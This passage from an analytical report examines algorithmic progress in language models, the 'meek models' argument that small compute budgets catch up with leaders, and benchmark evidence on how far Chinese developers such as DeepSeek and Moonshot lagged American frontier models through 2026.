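The second MIT study tried to explain a much larger estimate of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made that estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using results from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with a standard scaling law, in which a model's error at predicting text falls as its parameters and training data grow. They then let the value of each parameter and each piece of data rise at constant yearly rates, and chose the rates that best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Pilz and Heim used the same rate to argue that V3 was on trend.

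At that rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues called this projection naive and warned that their data contained no gain of even 10,000-fold. They also found that compute had contributed more than algorithms, accounting for between 60% and 95% of the improvement.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised the more basic objection that developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If a company with better methods gets good results with less data, data looks less valuable than it is, and the calculation overstates the progress in methods. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, the exponent that measures the value of data is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues got 0.04, which suggests that they overstated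 the yearly rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the calculation could instead understate progress if the companies with the best methods use the most data.

The objection also applies to the 809-model study. Its developer term removes lasting differences between companies, but a company may still put the most compute into its most promising designs. The regression's estimate of the effect of compute would then include gains that came from the designs.

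In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) built a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. To reach the same error, the model needed 1.87 times as much compute with the older way of keeping signals inside the network at a stable size, 1.67 times as much with the older procedure for adjusting parameters, and 1.44 times as much with the older way of representing word order. Going back to older schedules for the speed of learning made almost no difference.

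Gundlach and colleagues then compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. The modern model was 7.9 times as efficient, well below the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate gains. An old component probably works badly among modern ones, so replacing parts one at a time exaggerates what each new part contributes. They added rough estimates from other research for three things they had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs (a factor of 2), better data (3) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6). This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained in the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to account for.

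### Gains that grow with scale

Their explanation for the gap is that some inventions save more the more compute a developer has. The most important is the transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM and underlies V3 and nearly every other current language model. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each, where *L* is the error and *C* is the compute in FLOP:

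LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

The 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its error falls faster as compute grows. On these curves, every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating the curves to the typical budgets of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage.

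A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text also helps more at larger scales. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on model size. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the older one wastes more compute as budgets grow. At 2023 budgets, the newer rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

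All the other changes together multiplied the gain by 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two inventions that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

The experiments behind this result used very little compute. The largest model had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses on each token, and the final experiments took three days on eight old chips. The estimate for 2023 compute budgets therefore depends on extending the curves across about five powers of ten. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two inventions still account for most of the gain across that range,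 so the finding that scale matters is more reliable than the estimate of 3,360.

Other studies offer some support for this. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), who also trained small models, found in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that some techniques helped at every size they tried and were together worth up to 3.5 times the compute. Other techniques made small models worse but caught up as the models grew. The 809-model data may show the same pattern. In separate regressions on the large developers' models, shared progress was about 50-fold for the half with the most compute and less than twofold for the other half. But Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change when they tested directly whether compute had become more valuable over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates progress from a wide range of tests, had too little data to examine the question.

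Better data may explain much of what remains. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using the public methods and public datasets of different years, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, roughly half the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues had found. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which can train on more low-quality text without harm.

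Ho has since revised the 2024 estimate upwards, despite accepting that Whitfill's criticism could be "quite a devastating rebuttal". Writing for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times, once better data and the later stages of training are included. Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent inventions both matter, but that neither fully explains the numbers.

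### What a modest budget can and cannot buy

The two MIT studies seem to disagree about small developers. Mertens and colleagues found enormous efficiency gains below the frontier, while Gundlach and colleagues concluded that developers with little compute had gained far less from algorithms than the leaders had. Part of the explanation is that "small" refers to very different amounts of compute in the two studies. Minitron 4B, one of the smallest models in Mertens and colleagues' study, used thousands of times as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiment.

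By that standard, even a modest national project is large. At the price of V3's main run, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would cost about $20,000. A government that can afford to train a model like V3 can therefore get the full benefit of the transformer and of the better rule for dividing compute. It can also use mixture-of-experts designs, which gave DeepSeek its largest saving. Sanderson and colleagues think these designs help most above about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $160,000 at V3's price. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the designs' advantage keeps growing with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. This is encouraging for a state that wants a useful model at a fixed level of capability, especially if it can train on the outputs of stronger models.

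Matching the frontier is harder. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and it scores 90% on MMLU-Pro. By the 809-model equation, a country with equally good methods and V3's compute would score about 74%, or about 56% if the leader had used 10²⁷ FLOP to reach 90%. To match the leader, the country would need methods 30 times as efficient in the first case and 300 times as efficient in the second. These figures extrapolate beyond the equation's data. A test with a maximum score also eventually hides such gaps, which is one reason some people expect developers with small budgets to catch up in the long run.

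Inventions that favour scale make a given lead in compute more valuable. A developer with a hundred times as much compute as its rival would have about 27% less avoidable error if both used LSTMs, but about 35% less if both used transformers. This is an exception to the simple account of the access and performance effects, in which everyone gets the same proportional gain. Future inventions will determine whether the gap widens further. One that helps only at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, for instance, would be useless to a country training at V3's scale.

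Followers may also have trouble finding such inventions for themselves. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method can look unremarkable in a small test and prove very valuable in a large one. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A state without large clusters would often have to wait for a richer developer to run the decisive test, and then hope it published the result.

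## The argument that small budgets will catch up, and its limits

In the simple model of Pilz and colleagues, a small investor eventually reaches every capability but never catches up with a large one. In July 2025, three MIT researchers argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) that the gap would nevertheless stop mattering much. They compared the best models with "meek" ones, trained on a small budget that never grows, and concluded that the meek models would come close to the best because extra compute yields less and less improvement. This is the strongest theoretical case for the optimists of early 2025, since it does not require the small developer to be unusually clever.

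*The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray's article from MIT's business school, presented DeepSeek's R1 as an early sign that small budgets will catch up, but a single model is weak evidence of a trend over many years.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

The argument starts from a scaling law for loss, a model's error at predicting text:

*L* = 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

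*C* is effective compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the unavoidable part of the loss. The avoidable part shrinks by about 30% with every tenfold increase in compute.

In the example, two developers each start by spending $1,000 on a training run, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Every year, chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers get these gains, so even the fixed budget buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, which brings its total growth to about 14-fold. After *t* years, the gap in loss is:

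Gap = 1070 × [(3.92ᵗ × 10²⁰)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵]

| Year | Leader's spending on a run | Leader's avoidable loss | Avoidable loss with a fixed $1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.249 | 0.450 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.110 | 0.295 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

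The gap widens at first because the leader's avoidable loss falls by 34% a year and the small developer's by only 19%. But by year 5 the leader could improve by only 0.11, however much it spent, while the small developer could still improve by almost 0.3.

The example becomes unrealistic over long periods. By year 20 the leader would be spending about $110 trillion on a single run, roughly the output of the world economy. But the gap barely changed when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson let the leader's growth slow or stop after five years.

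### When the gap is widest

Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak, where α is the exponent and the three *g* terms are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment:

*t* = 1 / (α ln *g*ᵢ) × ln[ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ) / ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)]

With the values above, this is 1 / (0.155 × 1.27) × ln(2.64 / 1.37), or about 3.3 years.

The starting budget does not appear in the formula, which counts time from the date when that budget was enough to train the best model in existence. A bigger budget makes the gap smaller but does not change when it peaks. Suppose a state had spent the $100 million reported for GPT-4 on each training run since GPT-4's release in March 2023. By this formula, it would have been furthest behind in mid-2026 and would now be catching up.

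That date depends heavily on the exponent. The value of 0.155 comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on scaling. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had estimated 0.057, which puts the gap's peak after about nine years. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that the OpenAI estimate was low because the researchers left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, studied small models, and fitted a curve with no minimum loss above zero. The higher exponent is therefore the better one, but it isn't settled. A reanalysis of DeepMind's data, which Pearce and Song also used, gives 0.178 and a peak after 2.9 years. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in the small-model experiments on the transformer and the LSTM, which puts the peak after 5.6 years. For the state with GPT-4's budget, these exponents put the peak between early 2026 and 2032.

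Newer figures for chips and spending move the peak by only about a month. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold.

The factor of 2.8 for algorithms is more doubtful. It comes from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that Whitfill criticised, and small developers may not get gains of that size. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, discusses a useful test case. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, while Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. At the meek-models calculation's rate of 3.92-fold a year, it would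 have fallen about 14,000-fold.

New algorithms seem to help developers with little compute less than they help the leaders, so the small developer's methods may also improve more slowly. If they improve only 1.4-fold a year while the leader's still improve 2.8-fold, the gap becomes nearly twice as large and peaks after four and a half years. It still closes eventually if the small developer keeps improving at a steady rate.

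### A smaller gap but a longer lag

A small gap in loss can go together with a long lag. In the table, the fixed budget reaches an avoidable loss of 0.102 in year 10, nearly five years after the leader did, and the lag grows by almost half a year every year. So even if the argument is right, a state with a fixed budget would fall more and more years behind the frontier, though each year of lag would come to matter less.

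How much they matter depends on whether small differences in loss have much practical effect. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson gave two reasons to think they do not. One is that scores on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. At first neither developer's model does well, then the leader's pulls ahead, and finally both approach the maximum. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several right answers in a row, because a small error rate at each step adds up.

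The other reason concerns how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The paper's formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. The models become harder to tell apart, but 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two. People would need more text than an ideal observer, though testing the models on specialised knowledge would reduce the amount.

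The paper also leaves open whether the argument applies to newer ways of training. The loss curve describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and there is a limit to how well a model can do that. Reinforcement learning, which was used to train R1, can teach a model skills that are not in the text. The scaling law for loss gives no estimate of how quickly returns to reinforcement learning diminish.

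### Mixed evidence from released models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson checked their theory against models on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They compared the best overall score on MMLU-Pro with the best score among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap had closed quickly.

Falling prices help anyone who wants to use AI, but they are weak evidence about the cost of building it. The price of using a model does not show what its developer spent on training, and the leading companies sell cheap models too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the price of a given level of quality to distillation from ever better large models. Its author had no experience of training language models and wrote the essay quickly, so this is an informed guess. If it is correct, cheap models keep up partly because other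 developers keep paying to train large ones.

The MIT researchers did not know how much compute went into each model, so they tested the claim about training budgets using parameter counts as a rough substitute. These were available only for open models. On that measure the gap seemed constant or widening, and they called the data inconclusive. The timing did not fit well either, since they had expected the gap for 7-billion-parameter models to peak around 2027 but observed the largest gap in test scores in 2023 and 2024.

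They found clear convergence only among models at a fixed price to users. For a state that wants to train its own models, the argument that small budgets will catch up was still almost entirely theoretical. The regression on 809 models, which Thompson co-authored, is evidence against it for the period covered, since growing compute explained most of the improvement at the frontier.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

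In July 2026 a team that included all three researchers showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They considered two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the developers' scores eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not.

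The first theorem is that every measure with an upper limit is meek. As each developer's compute grows, its score rises towards the same limit, so the difference between the scores must vanish. Percentage scores on a fixed test are an obvious example. Loss is also meek, because it cannot fall below a minimum.

The second theorem covers measures that have no upper limit and grow smoothly enough. For these, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. For the developers whose effective compute grows 3.92-fold and 14-fold a year, log *C* rises at a steady rate, about 1.9 times as fast for the leader. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that grows like log log *C* leaves a permanent gap of fixed size. If the measure grows faster than that, the gap widens without end.

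Very few useful measures without a limit grow slowly enough to be meek. Raising compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, far beyond what anyone can build, adds only 0.69 to log log *C* in natural logarithms. In practice, then, whether a measure is meek depends on whether it has a limit. Fogelson and colleagues also proved that a measure's type stays the same if compute grows more slowly, as a power of time, though convergence then takes longer.

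They illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will see less and less difference between the most expensive models and cheap ones. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can do at a tolerable error rate. Tasks can always get longer, so this engineer will keep benefiting from the most expensive models.

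Both engineers may be using the same models, and the same fall in error rates produces both results. Once errors are rare, their rate is roughly proportional to avoidable loss, so halving the error rate takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute. Halving it again takes another 90-fold increase. The figure of 90 is as uncertain as the exponent used to calculate it. An exponent of 0.178 would make it about 50, and 0.093 about 1,700. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% adds only one percentage point of accuracy on a single step, but it raises the chance of getting a hundred independent steps all right from 13% to 37%.

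The researchers also applied the idea to time horizons, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They assumed that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months. They also assumed that a developer whose budget had stayed at GPT-4's level since March 2023 would advance at about 55% of the frontier's pace. The constants in their published code give these results:

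| Date | Time horizon: frontier | Time horizon: fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks: frontier | Success on one-hour tasks: fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| Late 2026 | 8 hours | 1.1 hours | 86% | 52% |
| March 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

On one-hour tasks, the fixed budget trails the frontier by 34 percentage points in late 2026 and by less than 3 points in 2033. Over the same years, the frontier's time horizon grows from 7 times the fixed budget's to more than 200 times. Fogelson and colleagues call these estimates stylised, and they are not a reliable forecast for 2033. But from the same data, one person could reasonably report that small developers were catching up and another that they were falling hopelessly behind.

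### Which advantages would spread to other states

Neither paper works out what this means for particular countries, but Thompson sketched two possibilities in slides for the World Bank that share the paper's title, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. If only big models have advanced capabilities, a few companies or countries dominate. If small models have them too, both developing countries and cybercriminals get better tools.

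The 2026 paper suggests that both will happen, for different capabilities. Applying this to states is a fairly direct inference. Performance has a natural limit on much of what a government might want from a national model, such as translating official documents correctly or answering questions about benefits. A middle power with a steady budget should eventually do these things about as well as anyone.

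Some dangerous skills also work this way. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can guide a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the harm may come from a model gaining this ability at all, with further improvements adding less. A state that could not afford to build such a model this year could build one later with the same money, even if it was still years behind the frontier.

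An advantage over a rival is different, because the rival keeps improving. In chess, any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the most expensive program is hardly better than a cheap one against people. But in several board games, researchers have found that playing strength grows as a power of training compute. If that continues, a program with faster-growing compute will win an ever larger share of its games against a cheaper program, at least where perfect play does not lead to a draw. Even a tiny lead may be enough where the prize goes to whoever comes first. Pilz and colleagues had made a similar point about financial trading, where a trader with a marginal speed advantage can exploit tiny inefficiencies.

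By the same reasoning, the largest spender might have a lasting advantage in cyber operations or military planning while the ability to carry out a particular cyberattack spreads widely. Even this is uncertain, because attackers and defenders use different skills. A defender might need a far better model than the attacker's, or might manage with a worse one.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that chip controls can preserve a lead over a rival where the valuable capability has no limit, but only delay the rival where it has one, provided that the rival's chips and algorithms keep improving at some steady rate. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson had already concluded that limits on total compute might not stop frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous, and that governments might also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. They described the present as a "governance window", in which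 a few large developers are still well ahead and rules can target them. But Lynch told Murray, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

If the gap does close, regulating AI capabilities may require many actors to comply, or enforcement built into the hardware. Fogelson and colleagues warn that hardware enforcement would take substantial new technology and political will. By "actors" they mean developers generally, but each developer is subject to some state's laws. An agreement to contain a spreading capability would therefore need more and more states to take part, including some that never came close to the frontier.

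## Chinese developers after DeepSeek: how far behind they stayed

China has far more engineers, chips and AI companies than any middle power. But its developers have much less compute than the American leaders, so their record since R1 is the best real test of how far a follower can get through efficiency. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Comparable figures are hard to find for DeepSeek and for Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, so "a tenth of the leaders' compute" only roughly describes the group.

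### From R1 to Kimi K3.1

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and then released V3.1. In November, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared these models with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out in August.

| Test (% correct) | R1 | R1, May update | V3.1 | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
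| GPQA (advanced science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

On MMLU-Pro, even R1 was only about two points behind GPT-5, because models were already scoring close to the maximum. On Cybench, K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 and solved little more than half as many tasks as GPT-5. However, it beat V3.1 by 50.5% to 36.7% on CAISI's other hacking test. CAISI still saw K2 Thinking's release as a sign of growing depth in Chinese AI, since DeepSeek no longer made the country's best model.

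DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. People reacted much as they had to R1. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, described a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares as investors considered another "DeepSeek moment". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of web-design coding.

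Good evidence supported some of the excitement. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated Moonshot's model level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier. K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, a test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work from thousands of files. The test's files and tasks are private, so Moonshot could not have trained on them. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June.

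Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that took full control of the target program, while K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. This skill is no longer at the frontier, but an open-weight model now has it, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

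Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. 问舟 (2026) reports in IT Home, a Chinese technology site, that Moonshot made the model from K3 with large-scale reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas, and that it uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion.

Figures for the compute behind these later models are scarce, but a rough calculation is possible. Zhipu trained its GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same amount of text, and K3 has as many active parameters as K3.1 Pro, the formula used earlier for V3 gives:

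6 × (104 × 10⁹ parameters) × (28.5 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about five times V3's compute, but a fiftieth of the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. It is about a sixth of 10²⁶ FLOP, which most of Anthropic's frontier models have reportedly not exceeded. The amount of training text is a guess, and reinforcement learning would add to the total.

### The lag in months

CAISI (2026) provides the most careful measurement of the overall lag. Its May evaluation found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

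CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with this probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model gets more credit for solving tasks that most other models fail, and a test on which every model does well has little effect on how the best models rank. CAISI plotted the abilities against release dates and compared the American and Chinese trends.

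V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on familiar kinds of tests, scoring 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA's hardest questions and 97% against 100% on competition mathematics. It was much further behind on tests that DeepSeek's report had left out. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. On a partly private test of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% against 79%. Overall, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

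DeepSeek's published results would have put V4 Pro only two months behind, so the choice of tests changed the apparent lag by a factor of four. CAISI's estimate is more credible. As a US agency, it may have its own reasons to rate a Chinese model poorly, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag in hacking skills, with recent open models performing like closed models released four to seven months earlier (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures come from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the lag was somewhat longer in simulated attacks on whole networks.

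Some other estimates show the gap closing quickly. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3 at 9.8 months behind the closed models, and the best open models of mid-2026 at only two to three and a half months behind. But this estimate relies on a version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that the firm has since replaced, and the replacement made a large difference. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* concludes that open models catch up with each generation in half the time they needed for the previous one. However, it measures how long they take to match the first closed model of a new era, and the closed developers may have released better models by then.

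### The October 2026 revision of the index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages a model's results on several tests, which the firm changes as models improve. When it changed them in 2026, Chinese models' scores fell relative to those of American models.

| Date | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 52 |
| June 2026 (version 4.1) | Claude Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.5: 55 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 44; Kimi K2.6: 43 |
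| October 24, 2026 (version 4.3) | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55; Kimi K3: 44 |
| October 27, 2026 (version 5) | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3: 32 |

The April scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the June scores are from the firm's announcement of version 4.1. That revision doubled the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 from 6 points to 12. A similar change later affected K3, whose score fell from 57 at its release in July to 44 by late October. Schock's German article *Aufholjagd* (2026) reports both K3 scores and K3.1 Pro's score of 55.

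In version 5, tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the score, a majority for the first time. Developers can train on public tests, either deliberately or by accidentally including the answers in their data. Private tests make this much harder.

After the revision, the best closed model, Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the best models whose weights anyone could download scored 32, a gap of 26 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reported the same gap and put it at 12 points before the revision. Artificial Analysis does not give the earlier figure, and AI agents wrote Le Fil IA's article, which summarised another French site. The figure is still plausible. It implies that the best released weights fell 14 points, from 46 to 32, and Le Fil IA reported that a dozen open models had lost between 12 and 16.

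Artificial Analysis itself reported a change from 3 points to 12. It counted K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, although Moonshot had only promised to release the weights. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the firm's better shows how close a Chinese developer had come, while Le Fil IA's shows what other people could download.

The 26-point gap lasted little more than a week. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But on November 18, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and ranked only third, behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). K3.1 Pro, at 46, was 15 points behind Neon and further behind the leader.

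Chinese developers training their models to pass the old public tests may explain some of the change, but it does not fit the details of version 5 very well. Artificial Analysis' published methodology lists nine tests, five of which are private and make up 60% of the index. K3.1 Pro was furthest behind Opus 5.5 on two of the other four. It scored 37% to Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and 34% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. These two tests count for 10% and 15% of the index, so they account for about 7 of the 12 points between the two models.

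K3.1 Pro did well on one private test, AA-Briefcase, where it beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which briefly led the whole index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It also had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of work at a computer's command line. So K3.1 Pro was at the frontier in some kinds of practical work but far from it in science and specialised knowledge, which the revision weighted more heavily.

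Ordinary users notice much less of a difference. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT Home reported in mid-November that the best Chinese models were about 40 points behind the leader. On Arena's scale, that gap means people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI's essay from April 2026 considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. It could invent better methods faster than they do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. It would have to gain more from these than the leaders do, because a method that both sides adopt leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

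Scarce compute may speed up invention by forcing developers to be clever. DeepSeek's compressed attention and its GRPO method are good examples. Developers also risk less when they try an untested idea in a small training run than in a very large one. But a developer with less compute can test fewer ideas, especially at the large scale needed to see the value of some of the best inventions.

The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Google and OpenAI, which have always had a lot of compute, produced the transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning model. Epoch AI therefore thinks developers with less compute probably invent more slowly, if anything.

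Copying is easier because methods spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and just knowing that something works encourages others to try it. Epoch AI's best example outside language models is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Academics built a rival within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design and using about half the compute. Their program scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

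Even a follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still be three months behind if the model took three months to train. The leaders can copy too, especially from Chinese companies that publish their methods. Economists' estimates of how much firms gain from their rivals' research also look far too small to make up for a tenfold difference, though Epoch AI admits that the comparison is loose. DeepSeek's openness may mainly help other followers. Zhipu's GLM-5, for example, uses a DeepSeek method for handling long texts.

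Distillation has the strongest evidence behind it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At a guess of 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass on R1's reasoning to several smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes. The results were as follows:

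| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

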